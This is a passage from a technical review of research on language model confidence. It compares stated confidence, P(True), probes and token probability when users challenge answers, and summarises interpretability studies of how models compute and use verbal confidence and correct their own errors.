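Subtracting the re-ask results removes some of these effects. An objection naming a wrong answer left all four measures between 0.07 and 0.27 lower than a re-ask did. Much of the disagreement in direction therefore comes from having a second turn at all, whatever the user says in it. Persuasion lowered both stated confidence and the internal measures, but by different amounts. These results are averages on one model and one dataset, and the comparison would be worth repeating with the shorter re-ask as the control.

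All four measures also failed to track accuracy when the user supplied the right answer. Accuracy was 0.275 higher than after a re-ask, but no measure was more than 0.02 higher. Perhaps the model could not distinguish these suggestions from wrong ones, but a calibrated measure would still have risen.

Tran concludes that the measures cannot all estimate a single underlying confidence. I don't think the data require that.

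A single underlying estimate could exist even if repetition inflates one measure of it and the wording of the re-ask lowers another. But the data show that the measures can't be treated as interchangeable. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for newer, larger models that answer only once. On 99 TriviaQA questions, DeepSeek's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.029, while its P(True) averaged 0.776, below its accuracy of 0.909.

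### Answers the model gives but rates as false

Averages over 200 conversations mix answers that changed with answers that stayed the same. P(True) looks far more informative once these are separated.

When a user's objection named a wrong answer, the model abandoned 30 right answers. P(True) fell by an average of 0.845 on those questions. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the model, when asked, must have given its new answers an average chance of at most 0.155 of being true. This looks more like deference than a changed estimate, at least as far as P(True) can show.

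Models also assign a lower P(True) to an answer when it comes from a user, but the largest difference Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found was 0.312, which could explain only part of a fall of 0.845. P(True) also rose by 0.148 when the model replaced a wrong answer with the user's right one.

The answer the user named affected P(True) more than contradiction itself did, although Tran describes P(True) as responding mainly to contradiction. The objections used the same five templates whether they named a right or a wrong answer, but P(True) fell by 0.258 in one case and 0.003 in the other. Contradiction may still have some effect, since the published averages imply that P(True) fell by about 0.14 on the 89 right answers that the model kept when the user suggested a wrong one.

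The calibration figures point the same way. These cover the 195 conversations with a wrong-answer objection in which the stated confidence was readable on both turns:

| Measure | AUROC before → after | ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.852 → 0.862 | 0.220 → 0.203 |
| Stated confidence | 0.564 → 0.729 | 0.497 → 0.375 |
| Probe, on held-out questions | 0.848 → 0.649 | 0.118 → 0.260 |
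| Sequence likelihood | 0.852 → 0.630 | 0.230 → 0.411 |

P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones just as well after the objection as before. Likelihood got much worse at this, probably because the model can copy a wrong answer from the user's message as fluently as it can repeat its own right answer.

Stated confidence went from barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones to better than either likelihood or the probe. If the model had just stated a lower number whenever someone objected, its ratings should not have become more informative about which answers were right. So the reported doubt carried some information about correctness, even though likelihood rose slightly on average over the same turn.

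P(True) is less steady in other settings. In the guessing games of Zhang and colleagues, an uninformative exchange lowered the same Qwen model's P(True) on the 20Q dataset from 0.81 to 0.68, while its stated confidence fell only from 0.86 to 0.81. The games used incomplete clues rather than trivia questions, but the result is a reason not to assume that P(True) ignores every uninformative turn.

### What the frozen probe follows

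Tran found that after a re-ask, the frozen probe's score rose by an average of 0.38 on the 81 answers that stayed wrong. Those answers account for the whole average rise of 0.15 across the 200 questions. P(True) rose by only 0.012 on the same 81 answers.

Because a measure of truth should not rise when a wrong answer stays wrong, Tran calls the score a "persistence readout", meaning that it is associated with the answer the model keeps. Tran does not claim that the score is a psychological state or that it causes the model to keep the answer.

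The name fits only some of the results. Persistence explains why the probe rose on errors the model kept, but not why it rose most, by 0.64, on wrong answers that the model replaced with right ones. The probe also fell by 0.35 on right answers that the model replaced with wrong ones. A measure of truth would likewise rise when the model corrected an error and fall when it introduced one.

Part of the rise could come from how the probe was trained. A probe that reads thousands of activations can fit 200 questions perfectly, and this one had an AUROC of 1.000 on its training data. Wrong first answers therefore scored near 0 and right ones near 1, so anything that disturbed the activations would have moved both toward the middle. For wrong answers, that would have looked like growing confidence.

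Tran tested this by training the probe on some questions and scoring others. On Qwen2.5-7B most of the rise remained, at 0.32 after a re-ask (95% interval 0.26 to 0.39). Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise of 0.20. The result did not hold on the other four models. Qwen2-7B's rise shrank to 0.07, with an interval that included zero, and the change became negative on Mistral-7B and Phi-4. On Qwen2.5-14B the probe's score fell after a re-ask but rose after agreement. Before this check, the probe's score had risen on errors in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, a count that Tran says overstates how general the effect is.

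Even the held-out result could also be explained by the probe getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a probe gives right answers an average score of 0.80 and wrong answers 0.25, and 59% of answers are right. If it could no longer distinguish them after a re-ask, both averages might move to the overall average of 0.57. The average for wrong answers would then rise by 0.32, even if the probe wasn't tracking persistence or anything else. The held-out probe did get much worse at separating answers after persuasion, with its AUROC falling from 0.848 to 0.649.

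Tran argues that this drop and the persistence effect are the same phenomenon. Scores for right answers that the model keeps should rise if persistence explains the drop, and fall if the cause is loss of discrimination. The published averages from the original fit imply that these scores fell by roughly 0.2 after persuasion, which favours loss of discrimination. But they started near 1, so only the held-out scores can show which explanation is correct.

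In another control, probes trained on shuffled labels did not show the rise on Qwen2.5-7B, so the rise is not something any random direction in the activations would produce. This control doesn't test the second explanation, because a probe trained on shuffled labels doesn't start with low scores on wrong answers that could then rise.

The probe's reading rose by 0.40 on the 67 of 81 errors that the model repeated word for word after the re-ask, so the rise doesn't depend on new wording. Since the text of these answers was identical, the preceding conversation must have changed the activations. Tran tried to confirm this by having the model read the answers again without the conversation, but could not reproduce the original activations closely enough to interpret the result.

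Two further findings make it hard to treat the probe as a measure of how sure the model is. First, when Tran let the model abstain if it was not confident, it abstained on 94% of the questions it had just got wrong twice, compared with 62% of those it had got right twice. So the probe's score had risen on answers that the model mostly declined to stand by. The frequent abstentions do fit the model's low stated confidence, and the proposal in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) that stated confidence tracks commitment. Second, the probe's score did not predict which errors the model would persist in after being told the right answer. Its AUROC was 0.39, 0.49 and 0.62 on three models, none distinguishable from chance, though Qwen2.5-7B was not among the three.

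Independent evidence suggests that a fixed direction in the activations can change its meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B's activations to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They replayed conversations in which the model seemed to make strange claims, for example about the spiritual power of chakras. The classifier came to score false answers as more factual than true ones on questions related to the conversation, but it stayed roughly accurate on general science questions.

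When the script had two copies of a model argue for and against being conscious, the classification flipped depending on which side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play rather than of changing beliefs. Their conversations were much stranger than asking a trivia question again, and the effect was small in a 4-billion-parameter model, so it may not explain the rise in Qwen2.5-7B. But it means that a frozen probe's accuracy on first-turn answers can't guarantee what it measures in later turns.

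### The predictions that failed

Tran's original preregistration predicted that stated confidence would rise under persuasion while the probe's estimate would not. Instead, stated confidence fell by 0.17. The preregistration also predicted that, after persuasion, the probe would distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence would. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero. In the later held-out comparison, stated confidence did better, scoring 0.729 against the probe's 0.649.

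The comparison of the four measures is exploratory because it emerged from the data after both predictions had failed. With this many messages, models and measures, some striking pattern was likely to appear by chance. The two later preregistered studies tested persistent errors and retrieved evidence, so they don't confirm anything about the confidence measures.

The fall in stated confidence is also largely confined to Qwen2.5-7B, the only model whose ratings fell after all four main messages on all six sets of questions. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four messages. The 3B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 didn't show the full pattern because their ratings rose slightly when the user agreed with them, which seems sensible. Llama-3-8B's ratings clustered at zero, and Tran marked them as untrustworthy.

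The measures also disagreed on four other models, but in a different pattern. P(True) again barely moved after a re-ask, while likelihood rose on three of the four models and the probe's average score fell on three.

The main experiments used open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and short English questions. Tran did not steer the activations, so the results can't show whether anything the probe detects affects the model's answers.

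### Why ECE fell in one study and rose in another

After persuasion, the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell from 0.497 to 0.375 in Tran's experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that it rose from 0.436 to 0.582 with the same model and dataset. The studies differ in several ways:

| | ECE fell | ECE rose |
|---|---|---|
| Objections | All named a wrong answer | One type in eight named an answer |
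| Length | One objection | Up to five turns, ending if the answer changed |
| Scoring | Text matching | GPT-3.5-turbo as judge |
| Sampling | Most likely token each time | Temperature 0.7 |
| Stated confidence | Read from a separate field | Requested for a given response |

The stopping rule can't be responsible, because it only affects which conversations reach the third turn. The scoring probably isn't responsible either, since *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 0.556 for the unmodified model on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, close to Tran's 0.59. Both kinds of objection lower accuracy, though the size of the drop can depend on the objection.

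A more likely cause is that some ratings started above the accuracy and others below it. In Tran's experiment, the model was underconfident on average. Its mean stated confidence was 0.28 when its accuracy was 0.59, and 0.10 when its accuracy was 0.44.

Other researchers find the reverse for this model. Li and colleagues report an ECE of 0.430 and describe the problem as overconfidence. That ECE fits a model that states nearly 99% confidence on average and is right 56% of the time. In the guessing games of Zhang and colleagues, the model stated 86% confidence on one dataset, where it was right on 25% of turns, and 69% on another, where it was right on 13%. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds that models from several families state high confidence in wrong answers and give ratings near zero almost only when they decline to answer.

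In the persuasion experiment, Zhang and colleagues describe Llama's sequence likelihood as overconfident but don't say whether its stated confidence was too high or too low. It was almost certainly too high. Ratings can't go below zero, so if they were all too low, ECE could not exceed accuracy. An ECE of 0.582 after the challenge would then require an accuracy of at least 0.582, which is about what the model achieves before anyone objects, and objections of this kind lower accuracy.

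When changes in a model's answers lower its accuracy, the expected calibration error (ECE) of overconfident ratings rises unless the ratings fall by as much. If the ratings were too low, the drop brings accuracy closer to them and can reduce ECE.

This explains only part of the fall that Tran found, because stated confidence dropped along with accuracy. The average gap even grew slightly, from 0.31 to 0.34. To see how ECE could still fall, let $U$ be the part of it from bins where confidence is below accuracy and $O$ the part from bins where confidence is above:

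$$U+O=\mathrm{ECE},\qquad U-O=\text{mean accuracy}-\text{mean confidence}$$

After the objection, $U$ fell from about 0.40 to about 0.36, and $O$ fell from about 0.09 to about 0.02. More than half of the drop in ECE came from the near disappearance of ratings that were too high. The model remained badly underconfident, and Tran rightly doesn't count the lower ECE as better calibration.

The two studies may agree on how far stated confidence fell. Zhang and colleagues mostly used objections that named no answer, and such objections lowered accuracy by 0.295 in Tran's data. If accuracy fell by the same amount in Zhang and colleagues' study, and stated confidence was too high throughout, the 0.146 rise in ECE means that stated confidence fell by about 0.15. Tran recorded a fall of 0.16 after such objections. The loss of accuracy is an assumption, but the calculation shows that ECE can change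 in opposite directions even when stated confidence falls by nearly the same amount.

The reason the model's ratings were so low to begin with is unclear. The prompt seems the most likely cause. Xia and colleagues found that smaller models' ratings vary more with how they are requested, and the prompt used by Li and colleagues included sample answers rated at 90% and 100%. The ratings may also have been misread. An earlier version of Tran's results divided them by 100 twice. The published figures correct this, but the average would still be too low if a few replies used a different unit from the rest. Asking for confidence with both studies' prompts on the same saved conversations would distinguish between these explanations.

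A model that starts out well calibrated would make the test easier to interpret. Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.048 on the 99 questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. Comparing its ratings with its accuracy after a challenge would show whether the ratings had fallen too little or too much.

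## How models produce a stated confidence

In Tran's experiment, stated confidence and the internal measures often changed in different directions within a single reply, possibly because a model computes its rating separately from its choice of answer. If the rating only restated the answer's token probability, the two might differ in scale but should rank answers in much the same order. Researchers have tested this explanation by altering a model's activations partway through its computation and checking whether the rating changes.

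### Three positions in a confidence prompt

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues ran such tests in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. The model holds a separate set of activations for each token in its prompt and updates them over 62 layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention can add information to a token's activations from earlier tokens, but never from later ones.

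The model first answered each question. A second prompt then showed it the question and its answer, followed by a request to place its confidence in one of ten classes. Three positions matter:

- The answer colon is the last token before the answer. The model produces the first token of its answer here.
- The post-answer newline is the line break right after the answer. The request for a rating comes later, so it can't affect the activations here.
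- The confidence colon is the last token of the prompt. The model produces its rating here.

Kumaran and colleagues compare two accounts of how the model produces the rating. In the just-in-time account, the model evaluates its answer only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer from the confidence colon. In the cached-retrieval account, the model evaluates its answer as soon as it completes it, stores the result at the newline and retrieves it when asked.

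### Evidence for a stored evaluation

The steering test added a direction, or its reverse, to the model's activations at one position and one layer. The direction was the average activation for highly rated answers minus the average for poorly rated ones. Steering at the newline raised or lowered the rating, with the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25. At the confidence colon, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. This order fits an evaluation that forms at the newline and then moves to the colon.

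Steering had no effect at the answer colon, the first answer token or the token just after the newline. It worked at the last answer token, where the model has already processed nearly the whole answer.

In another test, the researchers erased the answer's content by replacing its tokens with averages, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the newline, in a single layer, brought back part of the confidence, but restoring them at the next token brought back none.

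Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the newline holds only the content of the answer, which the model could turn into a rating later. They took the newline activations from a question with a low rating and inserted them into one with a high rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two highly rated questions had less effect, so the inserted activations must have carried something about the level of confidence. That could still be a general property, such as how familiar the topic is, which is hard to distinguish from a stored evaluation.

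They also blocked attention between chosen positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a single digit. Blocking the confidence colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking it from attending to an irrelevant token. Blocking it from attending to the newline changed about 21%. Blocking the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred at earlier layers, as expected if information flows from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

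These results favour cached retrieval, but even the most effective block left about four in five ratings unchanged. With the original prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the newline had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that, in this case, the information travels through the instructions between them, which run to more than one hundred tokens. Those tokens come after the request for a rating has begun, so some of the evaluation could happen there too. The paper describes cached retrieval as the dominant route rather than the only one.

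It is also less certain that models evaluate their answers in ordinary use. The test prompt began by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given before, which may have led it to evaluate that answer. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the newline activations would be identical if the model had just written the answer itself, but this is true only if all the preceding text is identical.

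### What the evaluation adds to token probability

Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the length-normalized average, together explained 10.0% of the variation in stated confidence. The newline activations explained a further 38.0%. In a separate comparison, activations at the answer colon predicted about 20% of the variation and those at the newline about 75%. So the activations contain some information about the model's certainty when it starts to answer, but changing them at that point doesn't change the stated confidence.

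Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. It still separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the average token log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

The newline also played a special role on maths and multiple-choice questions, in Qwen2.5-7B (where steering was weaker) and in most tests of a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. The same stored signal seems to help models detect their own errors.

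A model can add distortion when it turns its evaluation of an answer into a number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied the last position of the prompt in two 3-billion-parameter models. They chose questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, where substituting the right answer lowered the rating, and traced which parts of the network caused the difference in rating. Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones. The most important components were mostly in the middle and later layers.

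Because of how the questions were chosen, these components may partly encode a preference for the model's own answers, like the one Kim and Kang measured. Steering the components lowered the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.570 to 0.020, with a Brier score of 0.161, but it may have done so just by making the ratings uniformly low. A model that is right 20% of the time and always gives a rating of 20% would score almost the same, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Weaker steering gave a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146.

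### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model's activations contain better information about its accuracy than its confidence ratings do. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. In one prompt, they asked the model only to solve a problem, and in another, only to rate how likely it was to solve it. Unlike in the Gemma experiments, the model gave these ratings before any answer, so they couldn't draw on an evaluation stored after answering.

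A linear probe applied at the end of the solution prompt predicted how often the model would solve the problem over 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, its predictions correlated with actual accuracy at r = 0.80, though accuracy was averaged within bins, which tends to make a fit look better than it is. On individual held-out questions, the best probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, while a second probe explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

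Each probe's weights pick out a direction in the space of activations. Miao and Ungar compared the accuracy direction $w_a$ with the confidence direction $w_c$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_a,w_c)=\frac{w_a\cdot w_c}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}$$

This is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

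Orthogonal directions don't guarantee that the two probes give unrelated readings. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations $h$, the covariance of the readings is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_a\cdot h,\;w_c\cdot h)=w_a^{\top}\Sigma\,w_c$$

Suppose two activations always rise and fall together, and each probe reads a different one. Their directions are orthogonal, but their readings are identical.

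Miao and Ungar therefore also compared larger sets of directions. Removing the ten directions most predictive of accuracy left 96% to 99% of the explained variation in stated confidence. The strongest correlation they could find between the two sets was 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers and at most 0.40 in any layer. Accuracy and stated confidence are therefore weakly related inside these models rather than independent.

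The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar recomputed the confidence direction as the difference between average activations for high and low confidence, and the accuracy direction as the difference between those for high and low accuracy. When the model only had to rate itself, the cosine similarity between the two directions rose to 0.26. When the prompt asked for a rating followed by a solution, it fell as low as −0.63. The activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had solved anything, so the instruction to solve the problem must have caused the change. The paper's name for this, the "Reasoning Contamination Effect", is therefore misleading. The change is another reason to ask for answers and ratings separately.

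To correct the ratings, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set a target rating for each question. They then chose the steering strength that produced that rating on average. On maths problems, this lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

They conclude that the model is poorly calibrated because it doesn't use the information it has about its own accuracy when it states a confidence. The correction only partly supports this, because the good calibration comes from the probe, and printing the probe's prediction would have worked about as well. Like P(IK), the probe may also have picked up general signs of difficulty. The experiment does show that the model contains information about its accuracy and that its stated confidence largely fails to reflect that information.

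### Ratings and the decision to stand by an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, by Dharshan Kumaran, proposes that a model's stated confidence follows its readiness to stand by its answer more closely than it follows the answer's accuracy.

In the first stage of the experiment, a model answered a multiple-choice question and then rated its confidence in a separate request. In the second stage, it saw the question and its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain. The first stage didn't mention this choice. Kumaran then measured how well each kind of confidence predicted the decision and how well it predicted correctness. The difference is the decision-truth gap:

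$$\Delta_{DT}=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

For Gemma 4 31B on the factual questions in SimpleQA, confidence stated in words predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.80 but correctness with only 0.53, a gap of 0.26 before rounding. These are the gaps for all four non-reasoning models:

| Dataset and model | Stated, ten verbal classes | Stated, 0 to 100 | Token probability |
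|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

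Token probability predicted the two outcomes about equally well in six of the eight cases. Stated confidence usually predicted the decision much better than the other outcome, and this gap persisted when Kumaran removed a warning from the abstention prompt. The gap was also positive for verbal ratings in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset.

### Whether abstention is just a cutoff on the rating

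A gap like this could arise even if the rating measured only correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 90% confidence to 100 answers and 60% to another 100, and abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But 90 of the 150 right answers and 10 of the 50 wrong ones have the higher rating, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, a gap of 0.30.

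Kumaran raises this objection and answers it by removing from stated confidence whatever token probability can explain:

$$\text{stated}=\alpha+\beta\cdot\text{token}+\varepsilon$$

The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is the part of the rating that doesn't vary linearly with token probability. For the verbal classes, it predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. Kumaran argues that if the rating were only a noisy measure of correctness, this remainder would be noise and would predict neither. The part of token probability that doesn't vary linearly with the rating predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

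In several cases, the remainder of stated confidence predicted correctness worse than chance. This is probably a product of the subtraction, though Kumaran treats it as strong evidence against the cutoff explanation. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave a numerical confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers. A nearly constant rating can hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, yet its remainder had an AUROC of 0.215. Subtracting a multiple of the token probability from a constant reverses the order of the token probabilities, which turns their AUROC of 0.80 into 0.20. The same happens to a lesser degree whenever many answers share a rating, as they must on a ten-class scale.

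This problem doesn't undermine the main finding, because it also makes the remainder look worse at predicting abstention, so the median of 0.64 is, if anything, too low. A joint regression on all the measures avoids the problem. In that regression, the stated ratings added almost nothing to the prediction of correctness, a median of 2% of the explained variation. For abstention, the more useful of the two ratings alone added between 16% and 64%.

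The other half of the argument is weaker, because noise in the rating would also predict abstention if it affected the decision. If a model consistently overestimates its accuracy on geography, it will give its geography answers high ratings and commit to them, so this error will predict its decisions without predicting correctness. The results therefore show that something that doesn't predict correctness affects both the rating and the decision, but not whether it is a readiness to commit or a persistent error in the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

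### The decision in the activations

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations immediately after the answer, before the model was given the choice to commit or abstain. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appears once the model has processed its answer. The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity −0.01).

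A difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is not surprising in itself, because the decision is the model's own output, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have learned. Even a genuine but mistaken estimate of correctness would predict the decision better than it predicted correctness.

The steering test gives more direct evidence that the state behind stated confidence affects behavior. Kumaran computed one direction from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low token probability. Subtracting the part of the stated-confidence direction that lay along the token-probability direction left a component specific to stated confidence:

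$$w_{\text{stated, specific}}=w_{\text{stated}}-(w_{\text{stated}}\cdot\hat w_{\text{token}})\,\hat w_{\text{token}}$$

Here $\hat w_{\text{token}}$ is the token-probability direction scaled to length 1. Pushing Gemma 4's activations toward low confidence along the specific component made the model abstain more often. Pushing them toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with. The component specific to token probability also changed the abstention rate, so the decision to abstain depends on both components. Kumaran could not repeat this test on Gemma 3 because the two original directions were too similar to separate reliably (cosine similarity of about 0.80).

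### What token probability contributes

Token probability separately affects whether a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, models first answered multiple-choice questions with no way to abstain, then saw the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. For GPT-4o, calibrated token probability from the first round predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. The model abstained half the time when that probability was about 0.77. Adding stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models, even though stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

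In the same study, Gemma 3 27B abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly toward low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when steered most strongly toward high confidence. In a statistical analysis, a shift of probability from the abstention option to the answers accounted for 67.1% of the effect, and a change in the confidence the model required before answering accounted for 26.2%.

This evidence that confidence causes the decision is weaker than it looks, because the test is partly circular. The steering direction came from comparing cases where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining with cases where it was only slightly more probable, so it already contained a tendency to answer or abstain. Similarly, a shift of probability from abstaining to answering is almost the same as deciding to answer. The prediction from the first round is cleaner evidence, because abstaining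 was not yet an option when the researchers measured confidence.

Why token probability tracks correctness better is a separate question. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the difference between two answers' logits measures the evidence for one over the other. They had models that accept images make simple choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. Many of the images were equally difficult and differed only in irrelevant details.

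If the logit difference measures noisy evidence, it should grow on right answers as the task gets easier but shrink on wrong ones. To cause an error on an easy image, the noise has to outweigh strong evidence, and it usually does so by only a small margin. Qwen2.5-7B showed this pattern on the contrast task, where the slope of the logit difference against evidence strength was +8.08 for right answers and −1.11 for wrong ones. The pattern held for four models on three visual tasks and a memory task, but it disappeared in complex visual reasoning. So token probability can be a good measure of evidence in simple choices, but it may not remain one after a user objects. In the advice experiment, Gemma's token probabilities moved much further than the evidence justified.

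### Implications for revised answers

None of these experiments included challenges to a model's answer, so any conclusion about revision is an inference. If a model evaluates each answer after completing it, a second answer will probably get a new evaluation, with the user's objection in the context. The answer's token probability comes from an earlier stage, when the model generates the answer. Stated confidence may therefore change without a matching change in token probability, even for the same answer.

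When a user insists on A and the model switches from B to A, the user's message may give A a high token probability. The model's evaluation afterward could still produce a low confidence rating if A fits the question poorly. Tran found that P(True) falls after such switches, which hints at this, but P(True) is not stated confidence, and nobody has examined the post-answer activations in such conversations.

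A model's stated confidence could also fall when the model keeps its answer. If stated confidence partly reflects readiness to commit, an objection might make the model less ready to stand by the answer without changing its evidence for it. Stated confidence would then fall while the answer's token probability stayed the same, or rose because the answer had been repeated. The lower stated confidence would be a poor guide to whether the answer had become less likely to be right, though it wouldn't be false.

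Cached retrieval could also keep a rating too steady when the model revises its answer. The activations after the first answer remain available for the rest of the conversation, so the model could draw on its stored evaluation of that answer when it rates the second, even if the researcher has hidden the earlier number. Researchers could measure how much each evaluation contributes to the second rating by swapping the activations after the first answer with those from another question, then doing the same after the second answer.

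## Stated and internal confidence when a model corrects itself without new information

A user who writes "Please think again carefully" gives a model no evidence and no alternative answer. If the model changes its answer, the change can come only from its own assessment of that answer or from noise, including the effect of the request's wording. If the assessment causes the change, confidence measured before the request should predict which answers change.

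### Persistence as a measure of confidence

Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, treated persistence as a kind of confidence, since a model with high confidence in an answer should keep it. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 on causal judgement, logical validity and statistical puzzles, then asked the models to think again. They also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 and, for the two GPT models, recorded the token probability of the word that decided the answer, such as "yes" or "valid".

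On the validity questions, GPT-4o changed 18% of its answers, GPT-4 Turbo 88% and Mistral 98%. Mistral's accuracy fell from 68% to 33%, mostly because each question had only two possible answers, so reversing nearly all of them made most of its correct answers wrong. Stated confidence did not predict these changes. Both GPT models gave every answer on this task a confidence score of 100, and Mistral never gave one below 95.

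Token probability predicted whether the GPT models would keep their answers better than stated confidence did. They kept answers with higher token probabilities more often, though they still changed many with a probability of around 0.9. Token probability was only weakly related to stated confidence. On causal questions, GPT-4o's published median token probability was lower for answers it scored at 95 or more (0.9770) than for the rest (0.9999), but the two numbers may have been swapped.

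Asking for a score first also made the models less likely to change their answers. Given the same request to rethink, Mistral changed 71% of its causal answers when it hadn't been asked for a score and 1% when it had just given one. The rate fell from 50% to 33% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 4% to 2% for GPT-4o. A score left in the conversation can therefore affect the answer as well as later scores.

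Pawitan and Holmes concluded that these models have no internally coherent sense of confidence. Their results show that a model's persistence in an answer is a poor measure of its confidence. But they looked only at outputs and token probabilities, so the activations could have contained a more stable estimate.

Later work also separated two things that persistence mixes together. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, wrote accuracy after the revision as

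$$\mathrm{Acc}_2=\mathrm{Acc}_1\cdot CL+(1-\mathrm{Acc}_1)\cdot CS$$

where $CL$ is the share of right answers that stay right and $CS$ is the share of wrong answers that become right. They call $CL$ the "confidence level", but it describes behavior and involves no stated or internal reading. On school maths problems, GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers and corrected 23.9% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, because it had so few wrong answers to correct.

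Prompts that raise the share of right answers a model keeps usually lower the share of wrong answers it corrects, and vice versa. When Yang and colleagues used a prompt that stressed confidence, Llama 3 8B kept 96.2% of its right answers instead of 90.9%, but corrected only 14.6% of its wrong ones instead of 29.3%.

### A verdict between the two answers

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) split the revision into steps. The model first answered a trivia question and chose one of ten verbal confidence classes. In a new prompt, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct (Y or N). In a third prompt, they showed it the question, the answer and this verdict, and asked what it believed the correct answer was. The later prompts left out the confidence rating, so the rating couldn't make the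 model stick to its first answer the way Mistral's scores seem to have done.

Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 questions from TriviaQA and Qwen2.5-7B answered 3,500. After self-correction, Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% and Qwen's from 58.5% to 63.2%. Both models confirmed too many answers. Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, and Qwen confirmed 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones.

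The table shows how well each measure predicted the verdict. The answer log-probability is averaged over the answer's tokens so that longer answers don't score lower just because of their length. The probe read the activations at the line break after the answer, where the model seems to store its evaluation.

| AUROC for predicting the verdict | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.800 | 0.703 |
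| Answer log-probability | 0.665 | 0.750 |
| Both together | 0.832 | 0.812 |
| Probe | 0.986 | 0.961 |
| Stated confidence, wrong answers only | 0.703 | 0.655 |
| Answer log-probability, wrong answers only | 0.530 | 0.534 |
| Probe, wrong answers only | 0.958 | 0.917 |

(Gemma's figures differ slightly between analyses in the paper.)

According to the paper's summary, stated confidence predicts error detection far better than log-probability does. That is true for Gemma, but for Qwen log-probability was the better predictor. The results for wrong answers alone support the claim more consistently. Models reject wrong answers more often than right ones, so any measure that separates the two helps predict whether a model rejects an answer. When only wrong answers are considered, that advantage disappears, and log-probability drops almost to chance in both models while stated confidence does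 not.

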